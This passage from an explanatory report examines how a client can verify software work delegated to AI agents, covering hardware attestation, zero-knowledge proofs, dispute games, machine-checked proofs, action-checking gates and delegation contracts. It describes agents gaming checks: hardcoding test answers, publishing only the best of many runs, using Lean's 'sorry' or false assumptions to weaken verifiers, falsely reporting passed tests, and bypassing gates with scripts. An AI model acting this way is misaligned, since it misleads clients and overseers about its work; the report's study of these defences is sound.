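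The firm could instead attest the work of B's language model. P would then be the model, x the instructions it received, and y the patch it wrote. This could show A that the firm had used the expensive model it charged for, but it would not show whether the patch handles sales tax correctly. The test run is more useful to attest and is a far smaller computation.

ERC-8004 allows different methods of validation. The drafts list trusted hardware, zero-knowledge proofs, and re-execution by validators who have put down a deposit.

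### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's owner and its other software are not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can also sign a statement about what is running there. For the test run, this remote attestation would work as follows:

1. A sends the firm a random number that it has never used before. This is the challenge.
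2. The firm loads the test program into the isolated area. As it loads, the chip computes a hash of the program, called the measurement.
3. The program runs the tests and hashes the repaired code, the invoices and the results.
4. The chip signs the measurement, those hashes and A's challenge with a key that only the chip holds.
5. A checks that the chip's maker has certified the key, that the challenge is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches the value it expects.

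The challenge stops the firm from presenting an attestation from an earlier test. A must compute the expected value from source code it has read, or get it from somebody it trusts. If A asks the firm for the value, the firm can supply the measurement of a program that always prints "all forty correct". If the measured program is a general test runner that loads its tests from a separate file, the measurement doesn't cover that file, so the runner must hash it too.

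This method is useful for hidden tests. A can encrypt the thirty invoices it has kept back so that only the program inside the isolated area can open them. The firm then runs the tests on its own machine without seeing the invoices, and A doesn't have to see the firm's code before paying for it.

De Rossi and colleagues planned for a smart contract to check the chip's signature and record the result, so that no person or company has to act as judge.

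Researchers have defeated hardware attestation in the laboratory. In some attacks, they connected equipment to a computer's memory and extracted the chip's signing keys, which let them sign false statements. Manufacturers have fixed some weaknesses with updates, but they have generally said their products don't claim to protect against attacks that require physical access to the machine.

That reply shouldn't reassure A much if B's firm runs the tests on a computer in its own office, because the firm then has the physical access that such attacks need. The firm probably wouldn't attempt an attack over a $500 repair. For larger sums, A could insist that the tests run on a large cloud provider's machines, where the firm could tamper with the hardware only with help from someone at the provider.

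### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets A verify mathematically, without trusting a chip, that a computation gave a certain result, and the firm can keep some of the inputs secret. Blockchain developers call the version for language models and similar systems zkML, short for zero-knowledge machine learning.

The firm first publishes a commitment to the model, a short value that fixes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without revealing them. It then runs the model and records each intermediate result. The proof system represents the run as a long list of equations, one for each multiplication and addition, and the firm's software produces a proof that the recorded numbers satisfy all of them. A checks this proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

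A doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation, because a random test can expose an error in a large result. Language models spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the firm claims that multiplying table M by table N gives table Q, and that each has 4,096 rows and columns. Checking this directly takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. A can instead choose a random column r of 4,096 numbers and test whether

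M(Nr) = Qr.

This takes about 50 million multiplications (3 × 4,096²). If any entry in Q is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ. Proof systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a large prime p, so a wrong Q passes with probability at most 1 in p. Practical systems apply similar random tests to committed numbers, so that A never sees the weights.

The firm has much more work to do. A model with 8 billion weights uses each of them about once for every token it writes, so a patch of 5,000 tokens takes roughly 40 trillion multiplications, and the proof has to account for all of them. Singh describes zkML as the most expensive of the methods as of September 2026 and the one that offers the most assurance. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the firm has to round the model's weights first. The proof then applies to the rounded model, which may occasionally produce different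 output from the original.

A proof of the test run is more realistic, since adding up forty invoices takes very little computing. The firm could also keep the code until A pays. It could publish a hash of the code and prove that the code behind this hash gets all forty totals right, so A would know that the code passes before seeing any of it. The firm might still take the money and deliver nothing, so an escrow service would be useful. The service would only have to check that the hash of the delivered code matches the published one, without judging whether the code calculates sales tax correctly.

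Here the firm has to see the invoices, because its own software produces the proof. A should therefore make the firm publish the hash of its final code before A reveals the invoices, so that B can't write the totals into the code.

### Re-execution and the dispute game

The simplest way to check a computation is to repeat it. ERC-8004 requires the hash in a validation request to cover everything needed to rerun the job. It doesn't specify who reruns it, which could be a single trusted agent, a committee, or a service whose members lose a deposit if they give a false answer. If a committee of five decides by majority, three dishonest members can approve a false result, and checking the job takes five times as much computation as running it.

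A dispute game avoids most of this expense, because people repeat the computation only if they suspect a mistake. B's firm publishes its result and puts down a deposit. The required deposit depends on what the firm could gain by cheating and how likely it is to be caught. For a limited time, anyone who reruns the tests and gets a different result can challenge the firm by putting down a deposit of their own.

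The referee is a smart contract, and running the whole program on it would be too expensive, so it finds the first step on which the two sides disagree. Suppose the test run takes a million steps. Both sides agree about the memory's contents at the start, because the original request fixed the input, but disagree about them at the end. Each side submits a hash of the memory after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the disagreement begins in the second half; otherwise, it begins in the first. That leaves 500,000 steps to search, and comparing hashes at the midpoint of those leaves 250,000.

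After ten rounds, fewer than a thousand steps remain. After twenty, only one remains, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The sides agree about the memory before that step but disagree about it afterwards. The referee runs the step itself, perhaps the comparison of invoice 27's total with the correct one, and whoever was wrong loses their deposit. A computation of a billion steps would take about ten more rounds.

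This works only if every honest run gives exactly the same result. Ordinary computer arithmetic doesn't guarantee that, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding. In the standard 64-bit format,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1.

Graphics processors, which run most language models, may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can change the total. The change is usually tiny, but it can make the model choose a different word, which then changes the rest of the text. Two honest parties could therefore dispute a result, and one of them would lose its deposit. Developers can avoid this with whole-number arithmetic or a fixed order of operations, but this usually makes the model slower. B's tests are easier to repeat if the program counts money in whole cents and doesn't use the current time or fetch anything from the internet.

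The game also needs at least one honest party to rerun the work and object in time, or a false result stands. A party that never finds an error earns nothing, so parties may eventually stop checking a firm with a long record of honest results. One developer on the *ERC-8004* discussion thread describes a service that allows 24 hours for challenges, and up to 48 when the network is busy. Everyone has to wait that long even if nobody objects.

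A can be the honest party itself, since it can rerun forty tests in seconds. It may still need the dispute game to convince somebody else. If an escrow service holds the $500 and B's firm insists that the tests passed, the escrow service can use the game to find out who is right without having to run or understand the software.

### InterSAGE: checks inside the protocol

Agents that use A2A are free to ignore ERC-8004. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposes making verification part of every exchange between agents, through a set of checks that A2A or MCP messages would carry. An earlier design by some of the same researchers relied on a blockchain, which brought delays and fees, so InterSAGE uses ordinary digital signatures and a central registry.

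The registry issues each agent an identity card that names its developer, its operator and the setting it runs in, and contains a hash of its code. The card also lists everything the agent may ever do. To advertise a skill, an agent needs a credential signed by whoever supplied that skill. A would know more about B than an A2A Agent Card reveals. However, the registry checks the hash when it issues the card, which doesn't prove that B is still running that code when A calls, and trusted hardware gives better evidence of this.

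Before they work together, the two agents exchange signed random numbers and receive permissions for the session. These permissions are limited to what both cards allow:

session permissions = A's permissions ∩ B's permissions ∩ B's own policy.

Suppose A and B may both read and edit code, but only A may open customer records and only B may run programs. In their session they may only read and edit code, so B can't open the customer records, but it can't run the tests either. People often delegate work because the other party can do something they can't, and the formula seems to exclude those cases unless A's card also covers B's work.

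The published steps also appear to contain a mistake. In the hardware example, the chip signs the number that A sent, which proves that the chip is responding now. In InterSAGE, each side signs a number it chose itself. An attacker who had recorded B's signed number in another conversation could send it to A, and A could not tell from the signature that it was old. Both sides then compute a shared secret from the numbers and signatures they exchanged. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can read all network traffic, and such an attacker could compute the same secret unless something else encrypts the exchange. A full specification could fix both problems, and the paper leaves formal verification to later work.

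During the session, a protected program called the kernel signs a record of every action. Each record includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old record breaks the chain. B's language model has no access to the signing key, so it can't forge a record. B's firm may be able to, because the lowest of three security levels keeps the key in an ordinary file on the operator's computer. With the key, the firm could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. Zou and colleagues suggest regularly sending the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, which would expose a chain rewritten afterwards.

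The InterSAGE paper gives no measurements of how much the system would slow agents down. It notes that two agents that verify each other directly need at least two separate exchanges with the registry, which might not matter for an hour-long repair but could for an agent that makes hundreds of short calls.

InterSAGE mainly covers who an agent is and what it may do. Its security analysis addresses "identity and authorization limits, not cognitive correctness", so B could hold a valid card, stay within its permissions, sign every action and still get the tax wrong.

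### When the test run is genuine

Whichever method the firm uses, an attested test run would reveal some of the ways in which the repair can go wrong and miss others:

| Problem | Would A find out? |
|---|---|
| C never ran the tests | Yes, because the firm has no valid attestation |
| B changed the code after the tests | Yes, because the hashes differ |
| The code looks up the forty totals instead of calculating them | No, because it really does pass |
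| None of the invoices has two discounts | No, because the program ran exactly as claimed |
| The correct totals that A supplied use last year's tax rate | No, because the program compared the numbers it received |

Outside information causes a similar problem. If the test program downloads the current tax rate from a website, trusted hardware can show that the program received a rate of 10%, but not that 10% is the legal rate. De Rossi and colleagues mention zkTLS, a kind of proof about data sent over an encrypted web connection. It could show which website the rate came from, but not whether the website was up to date.

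Attestation also doesn't reveal repeated attempts. If the firm attests the work of B's language model, it can run the model twenty times and publish only the best attempt, with a genuine attestation. A could require the firm to register every run before it starts, but A would then need a way to detect unregistered runs.

For the invoicing repair, most of this machinery isn't worth using, because A can run the forty tests itself. A could not practically repeat a financial simulation that took a week on the firm's own machines and used data the firm couldn't share, so it would have much more reason to pay for an attestation.

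## Machine-checked proofs and programs

An attested run of forty tests checks the code on forty invoices. To cover every invoice the company could send, someone has to prove a property of the code itself, in steps a machine can check. The proofs in this section show what a program does on any input, whereas a zero-knowledge proof shows that a program ran on a particular input.

### A proof that comes with the code

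Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which states formally what foreign code may do.
2. The producer writes the code, proves that it obeys the policy and sends the proof along with the code.
3. The receiver computes a formula from the code. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
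4. A small checking program confirms that the proof really proves this formula, and the receiver runs the code without further checks.

Finding a proof can be slow and may need human help, but checking one is quick, so the producer does most of the work. The receiver doesn't have to trust the producer or know who it is. If somebody tampers with the code in transit, the old proof will usually fail. If it still passes, the altered code is also safe. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied the idea to programs that run inside an operating system's core, where a faulty instruction can crash the whole machine.

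Machine-checked proof suits the invoicing repair better than most of the methods discussed so far. A needs only the code, the specification and the proof, so B's firm can keep its logs, prompts and working methods private, as opaque execution allows. The check doesn't depend on whether B was honest or whether C ever ran a test.

A still has to trust the checker and the program that computes the formula, which is often much larger than the checker. In one implementation that program had 23,000 lines, and a bug in it could make the checker approve a proof of the wrong formula. A also has to trust the policy. Necula's main example is a hand-optimized function that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the function reads only memory it is allowed to read and returns a whole number. A function that always returned zero would satisfy the same safety policy, because the policy doesn't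 require the sum to be correct.

### How Dafny and Lean check a proof

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the specification next to the code. Dafny turns both into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a proof. The programmer often has to help by stating what stays true each time a loop repeats. If the solver fails to find a proof, Dafny rejects the program, even if the program is correct.

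Lean is a proof assistant, in which a person or a model writes the proof and a small core program checks every step against a few basic rules. Mathematicians use it to prove theorems, and a theorem can also be about a program. Suppose a program sorts a list by taking one item at a time and inserting it at the right place among the items already sorted. An empty list is in order, and inserting an item at the right place in an ordered list keeps it in order. These two short arguments prove that the result is in order for lists of any length, and so for infinitely many inputs.

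### What counts as sorted

Suppose the company wants its invoice amounts listed from smallest to largest, and A's specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that returns an empty list satisfies the specification for every input, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. Dafny would accept the program, and the proof would be valid.

A could add that the output must contain every amount in the input and no others. The program could then turn 5, 3, 5 into 3, 5 and lose an invoice. The specification has to count copies as well, which in Dafny takes two lines:

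```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

The first line requires each item in the output to be no larger than any later one. The second requires the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Together they are a complete specification for sorting numbers, but not for sorting invoices if the company wants the older of two $40 invoices to come first.

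With the proof, A has to check whether the two-line specification describes what the company wants, instead of whether the program sorts correctly on inputs that nobody tested. This is usually easier because the specification is shorter than the program.

The tax repair is harder to specify. Suppose a $100 item has two discounts, of 20% and 10%, and sales tax is 10%. If both discounts apply to the original price, the discounted price is $70 and the tax is $7.00. If the second applies to what remains after the first, the discounted price is $72 and the tax is $7.20. "Compute tax on the discounted price" allows either reading. Writing a formal specification is useful because it forces somebody to choose one. But if B chooses the wrong one, B can prove that the software meets the specification even though it charges the wrong tax on every such invoice.

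B could also add a condition that the rule applies only to invoices with at most one discount. The proof would then succeed, but invoices with two discounts would still be unprotected. A should therefore read a guarantee's conditions as carefully as the guarantee itself.

A can also test the specification before anyone attempts a proof. It can check that the specification accepts the forty correct totals and rejects both the old faulty software and some deliberately bad programs, such as one that never charges tax. If the specification accepts any of the bad programs, it's too weak. These tests can't show that a specification is complete, but they are easy to run and would have exposed the empty list immediately.

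### How often models produce verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured how well language models write code together with a proof. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes code from a description in ordinary language and may introduce bugs. Their benchmark has 12,504 formal specifications written in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). One task is to add two numbers written as binary strings, and its specification requires the output's value to equal the sum of the inputs' values.

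A model was given a specification and had to fill in the code and the proof. If the verifier rejected an attempt, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in total.

| Language | Best single model | Tasks it solved | Tasks solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 18% | 27% |

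The last column gives the paper's headline figures, but a firm that uses one model should expect results closer to those in the third. Models generally wrote the code easily but struggled with the proof. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean's rate was low because models had learned to use it mostly for mathematics. Verus also requires the programmer to handle details such as numbers that grow too large for their storage format.

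A low success rate is much less harmful here than with ordinary tests, where repeated attempts can get a wrong patch through. A sound verifier with a complete specification never accepts a wrong program, however often B tries, so accepted work is reliable even when only 3 in 100 attempts succeed. B's failed attempts use time and computing but don't reach the company's customers.

This holds only if the model can't weaken the check. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny lets a programmer assume a false statement, from which anything follows. A model can also replace the required result with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues wrote a program to detect such tricks and kept the specification out of the models' reach. A would need the same precautions with B.

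Most of the tasks required a single function, and a typical solution took fewer than 100 lines. The tax calculation might be that short, but the whole invoicing system would not. Writing a specification for an existing system, with its database and printer, would be a large project of its own.

The models are also from 2025, and models had been improving quickly. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, where the model had to supply only the proof, the best single result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. More recent evidence comes from mathematics. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published by OpenAI on 1 August 2026, presents ten results by an internal model, all with Lean proofs. The document is 249 pages long, but a machine can re-check each proof, as noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points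 out. Success with theorems doesn't guarantee success with business software, but both require a model to produce long arguments that a machine accepts.

### Do models write the specification that people meant?

If B writes both the specification and the code, A has to know whether B has translated the request correctly. Bursuc and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They had models translate many of their specifications from another language or from ordinary text, and another model then compared each translation with its source.

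The researchers also inspected a random sample of the tasks that models had solved, five from each source in each language. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the proof was valid but the program solved a different problem from the one intended. Models didn't cause all of these errors, since some of the weak specifications came from people who had left out part of their own description.

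When a specification was weak, the models often submitted a trivial solution. Bursuc and colleagues call this correct behaviour, and it was correct under the rules of the task. But a client whose specification leaves out a requirement is likely to receive software that does not meet it.

In a smaller experiment, models also received the description in ordinary language. This didn't make them significantly better at producing code that passed the verifier. A verifier can't determine whether the description brought the code closer to what people wanted.

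New problems on the Lean project's leaderboard for AI formalization are carefully reviewed before they are accepted, and a program checks the submitted solutions. A company could sensibly divide the work the same way, by having a person approve each specification and leaving the proofs to machines. The reviewer would need to read formal logic, or at least see enough invoices worked out under the specification to notice a wrong amount, such as $7.20 instead of $7.00.

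### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, far more than people could quickly read (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The manuscripts formed 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

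Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's count of manuscripts with machine-checked main results as 300 out of 719, or about 42%, all formalized in Lean. No proof checker had confirmed the main results of the other 419, and OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors.

The count was 719 because OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to correct problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

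Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found the error behind the three withdrawals. It also cites a report that some of the other corrections addressed flaws that had invalidated a manuscript's conclusions.

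By late November, independent checking had covered only part of the collection, and Infobae still put the formalized share at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that lacked a Lean proof. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) describes how this uncertainty affects young researchers, who can't tell whether a problem they have worked on for years is closed or will reopen.

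A client that receives hundreds of results from agents in a week would be in a similar position. The model produces a manuscript without a Lean proof in three hours, but an expert may need weeks to read it, so unchecked work piles up. Someone still has to read a manuscript that has a Lean proof, but they can start with the formal statement.

### When the proof and the text disagree

A Lean proof can be correct even though the argument it is supposed to check is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. The claim is that

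x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

This is true because the left side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given a "proof" that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. That expression is −1 when x is 0, so the argument fails. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors. Lean accepted it, and a user who looked only at the result could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

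Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real research. In September 2026, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. One step in the written proof limits how sharply a function can vary. To control a given number of derivatives (successive rates of change), it uses four more derivatives than that of another function. The corresponding Lean step uses five more, so its result is weaker because it requires more information. The two versions also use different calculations for this step.

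They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the theorem appears to be proved, but the written proof still needs its own review. That review matters to mathematicians, who want to understand the argument and reuse its steps.

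Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That rules out a perfect translator, but people, or even a model, can still compare a particular text with its translation. GPT-6 Astra identified the difference between four and five derivatives when the researchers asked it to look.

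In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects to the certificate for another reason. He believes claims that Lean has verified but considers this an appeal to authority, since he hasn't convinced himself of the result. This is a fair complaint from a mathematician who aims to understand. It matters less to the company in the invoicing example, which wants correct invoices and doesn't need to understand why the code works.

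The company can also avoid most of the translation problem by requiring a proof about the exact code it will install. If B proves something about a simplified Lean copy and delivers a separate Python program, the company again relies on B's translation. Dafny can convert verified code into some ordinary programming languages, which leaves much less room for a mismatch, although A then has to trust the converter.

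### Rules that check each action

B could behave improperly while writing flawless code. For example, it could prove the tax calculation correct but also give C a login to the customer records. Researchers have therefore applied formal rules to an agent's actions, using a conventional program to check each tool call before it runs.

Take the rule that B may not report "done" unless the tests have passed since its last edit. If t is the step at which B reports, the rule is

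report(t) ⇒ ∃s < t: passed(s) ∧ ¬∃u (s < u < t ∧ edit(u)).

In words, the tests must have passed at some earlier step s, with no edit between s and the report. A program can enforce this with a single switch. Passing tests turn it on, any edit turns it off, and a report goes through only when it's on. In the trace where B edited the tax calculation again after C's tests, the program would have blocked "done, all tests passed" and prompted B to rerun the tests.

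*Sapien* (2026) works like this switch, but with more positions. It generates a policy from the user's request and turns it into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur. Before each tool call, it checks whether the current state permits the call with its specific arguments. It updates the state after an allowed call returns. The agent can read the policy in advance, and each refusal lists the argument that failed and the condition it did not meet, so an honest agent can correct itself.

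*NOMOS* (2026) converts a company's written policies into rules. Checking these rules takes microseconds and needs no language model, so it would add almost no time or computation to a repair. The facts behind each decision come only from real tool results and from what the user has written, so B can't open the gate by claiming that the tests passed. Other systems leave the decision to a second language model that reads a checklist. That allows for vaguer rules, but each check requires another model call, and the second model can make mistakes.

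*Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's whole plan before the first step. Each tool has a precondition, and the plan passes only if the precondition must hold whenever the agent reaches that tool:

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v).

Here Σ(s) is what has been established at point s in the plan, g is the condition for taking that branch, and Pₐ(v) is what tool a requires of its inputs v. Suppose the tool that opens customer records requires the company's approval. A plan that opens them only "if the company has approved" passes, while one that opens them regardless fails and B can't start it. Soteria also checks that the plan can't get stuck and records which tool results contributed to each value. Those records could support a rule against sending C anything that came from a customer record.

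Checking the plan first prevents a later refusal from leaving the job half-finished. But B can't always plan that far ahead, since it may have to read the code before it knows which files to change. Checking individual calls suits such exploratory work better.

A gate should stop every call that breaks a rule as written, provided the call passes through it and its facts are correct. The share of unwanted actions it catches depends on how much of what the company wants is covered by the rules. Suppose the company would object to 100 of B's attempted actions, and the rules cover 80 of them. The gate catches 80%, even if its logic is perfect. A model that turns a policy into rules can also misread it, just as B can misread a tax specification. *NOMOS* describes an earlier system in which a model rewrites its guard code until the code passes tests based on examples that a model also generated.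 If the code and the examples reflect the same misreading of the policy, the tests will still pass.

The gate also has to detect what an action does. If B may run any command on its machine, it can edit the tax code with a short script instead of the official editing tool, and the switch stays on. The company could give B only a small set of narrow tools, which would make the rules easier to enforce but B less useful.

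A gate that blocks actions also can't make B act. It can stop B from reporting before the tests have passed, but it can't make B ask whether last quarter's invoices need correcting too. If the gate runs on the firm's own computers, A needs an attestation or other evidence that the firm didn't switch it off.

### Work that formal checking can't reach

Formal checking needs a property that somebody can state precisely, and much delegated work has no such property. Nobody can prove that an apology to overcharged customers strikes the right tone or that a new invoice design looks professional. A program can confirm that the letter mentions the refund and has fewer than 200 words, but a bad letter could meet both conditions.

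Checking research has the same limit, even in mathematics. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it was worth proving or that anyone can learn from the proof. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop, and that another mathematician could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Several mathematicians found some of the questions in the manuscripts so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Checking every manuscript in Lean would not settle these complaints.

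A proof, like an attestation, cannot establish facts about the world. It can show that the software multiplies the discounted price by the tax rate in its settings, but not that the rate is the legal one or that the customer lives at the address in the database.

Splitting a task can isolate the part that allows a proof. The company could divide its request into four pieces:

| Piece | How to check it |
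|---|---|
| Calculate tax from a price, its discounts and a rate | Machine-checked proof |
| Look up the current rate | Compare with the tax authority's published rate |
| Find last quarter's overcharged customers | Rerun the old invoices and have a person examine a sample |
| Write to those customers | Have a person read the letter |

This leaves a person with one letter and a sample of invoices to read instead of a whole software repair. The combined pieces also have to fulfill the original request. If one agent's verified code takes a 10% tax rate as 10 and another agent's lookup returns it as 0.10, both can meet their specifications and the tax will still be wrong. Somebody has to specify what passes between the pieces and check that the combined result is right.

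When the parts do fit, proofs combine much better than tests, which let errors build up along a chain. If all five steps of a repair have proofs, and their specifications together imply the overall specification, the whole meets it too. But five specifications also give people five chances to misunderstand the company. If each has an independent 10% chance of leaving out something important, the probability that all five are right is

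0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

Splitting the task further would make each proof easier to find, but it would add specifications that somebody has to get right. Splitting makes sense for the tax calculation, which has a clear input and output. It would not help with the letter, because the letter's tone depends on all the sentences together.

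## A Google DeepMind proposal: contracts, deposits and liability between agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev and colleagues, February 2026) also begins by splitting a request until each part has its own check. Its framework covers a delegated task from choosing a worker agent to deciding who pays if a fault turns up later. Tomašev and colleagues built no system and ran no experiment, and they present their suggested additions to A2A and other protocols as illustrations.

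### Agreeing on the check before the work

The central rule, contract-first decomposition, is that an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can check the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, resource-intensive or complex to check, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part has a check that the available worker agents can support, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

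"Get the invoices right" fails this rule. A could split it into "compute tax on the discounted price", which it can check on the forty sample invoices, and "change nothing else", which it can check by comparing every other field before and after the repair. B also needs a way to check the testing before it gives that work to C. For example, B could plant a known bug in a copy of the code and see whether C's tests catch it.

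The contract pairs each requirement with its check and a penalty for failing it, which makes it a commitment in Singh's sense with money at stake. It should also protect the worker agent, B, for instance by compensating it if A cancels halfway. If B drops out and A has to hire a more expensive agent, B may have to pay the difference.

Tomašev and colleagues would add a field to A2A's task record for the evidence that B must return, such as a signed test log. An agent that can't produce this evidence would have to decline the job before starting. This would fix a weakness of A2A, but it guarantees only that a check exists. If none of the forty invoices has two discounts, the wrong repair would still satisfy the contract, even though the contract is precise.

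### Watching the work and accepting it

The contract also settles how closely A may watch. The framework describes monitoring along five axes, each with a lighter and a more intensive option:

| Axis | Lighter option | More intensive option | Possible choice for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The final result | The steps along the way | The result and the test runs |
| Observability | Infer progress from side effects, such as changed files | Ask for updates or receive them automatically | A2A's status updates |
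| Transparency | Inputs and outputs only | Reasoning and memory as well | Inputs and outputs, since B's firm keeps the rest private |
| Privacy | The worker agent reveals its data | Cryptography confirms the work without revealing the data | Reveal the data, using invented customers |
| Topology | The direct worker agent only | The whole chain, through signed reports | A signed report from B about C |

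The last row covers C, whose work A can't see through A2A. In the proposal, B monitors C, signs a summary such as "quality score: 0.87" and sends it to A. A then has to judge how well B monitors others. An outside certifier might help, since A otherwise has only B's opinion of an agent that B chose.

Once B delivers, A can verify the work in four ways. It can run the repaired code itself, which takes by far the fewest resources for this repair. It can pay an outside auditor, or ask for a cryptographic proof that the tests ran as claimed. Or it can have several agents judge the work and reward those who agree with the majority, on the theory that agents who don't know each other will most easily agree on the true answer.

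A then signs a receipt stating that B completed the task to the given specification, with the date. The receipt enters B's permanent record and releases the payment, which a smart contract holds in escrow. This improves on A2A's "completed" status because the agent that requested the work makes the statement. B gives C a similar receipt for the testing, and passes C's signed evidence to A along with the code.

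For work that is harder to judge, the framework requires B's firm to put down a deposit before starting, say $500 on a $500 job. The work counts as successful unless A objects within a fixed period. To object, A must put down a matching deposit. If a program can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

The contract must specify which default applies, because the two defaults favour opposite sides. If payment needs A's signature, A can take the code and avoid paying by never signing. If silence counts as approval, B's firm gets paid for faulty code if A is slow to notice the fault.

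### A fault found after payment

Suppose A has 30 days to object. The forty totals are right, so the escrow contract pays B's firm and returns its deposit. On day 45, a customer complains about an invoice with two discounts, and the company finds it owes customers $3,000 in refunds.

The dispute period is over and no money is left in escrow, but the framework still provides two remedies. B's reputation score falls, and A can hold B liable under their contract. B can't excuse itself by blaming C, but it can then hold C liable under its own contract with C.

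How much B's firm recovers from C's operator depends on what C promised. If C agreed to run 12 tests and ran them, B's firm bears the whole loss. If C agreed to test every combination of discounts and skipped some, C's operator owes B's firm money. Either way, A doesn't need to work out from a trace which agent made the decisive mistake, which is a big advantage because models often get that wrong.

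The remedies depend on the firm behind B. A firm that can register a new agent for a few cents has little reason to fear a bad score, and a bankrupt firm can't pay. A could ask for a longer period that covers the first full month of real invoices. B's firm would then wait longer for its $500 payment and $500 deposit, and would probably charge more.

### Who answers under ordinary law

The overcharged customers have no contract with A, B or C, so a chain of contracts between agents does not directly protect them. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, does consider such outsiders. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that this law addresses the principal, the agent and the third party who deals with the agent.

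*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) defines two relevant legal doctrines. Under vicarious liability, a principal is liable for harm that its agent causes to a third party within the scope of their relationship. Under negligent supervision, the principal is liable for its own failure to train or supervise the agent. By analogy, the company would owe its customers the refunds whichever agent was to blame, and its position would be worse if it had installed the repair without testing it.

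It is only an analogy, because courts developed these rules for human agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law as a guide, without claiming that it applies directly. It suggests a comparable rule for the businesses that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The rule would cover only harm they could foresee, and would set a higher standard for agents built for a particular field. A firm that sells B as a specialist in tax software would have a weak defence under that standard, since anyone could foresee an invoice with two discounts. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says it is uncertain how the established doctrines will adapt.

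*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that nobody can sue an agent, so a smart contract must serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. The company can't sue B, which is a program, but it can sue the firm that runs B. A smart contract can also only distribute money that somebody has paid into it. Even if the fault had appeared in time, the company could have recovered at most $1,000 of the $3,000 through the contract. Deposits are most useful when the other party is anonymous or abroad and a lawsuit would be hopeless.

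### When honest work pays

Tomašev and colleagues expect deposits to make honest behaviour the rational choice, but they don't calculate how large a deposit has to be. A simple model gives an idea. Let P be the payment, c what the work costs B's firm, D the deposit and q the chance that A checks. The check misses bad work with probability m and wrongly condemns good work with probability a. A firm that fails the check loses both the payment and the deposit. On average, it earns

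honest work: P − c − qa(P + D)

cheating: P − q(1 − m)(P + D)

Cheating here means delivering something worthless at no cost. Honest work pays at least as well if

q(1 − m − a)(P + D) ≥ c.

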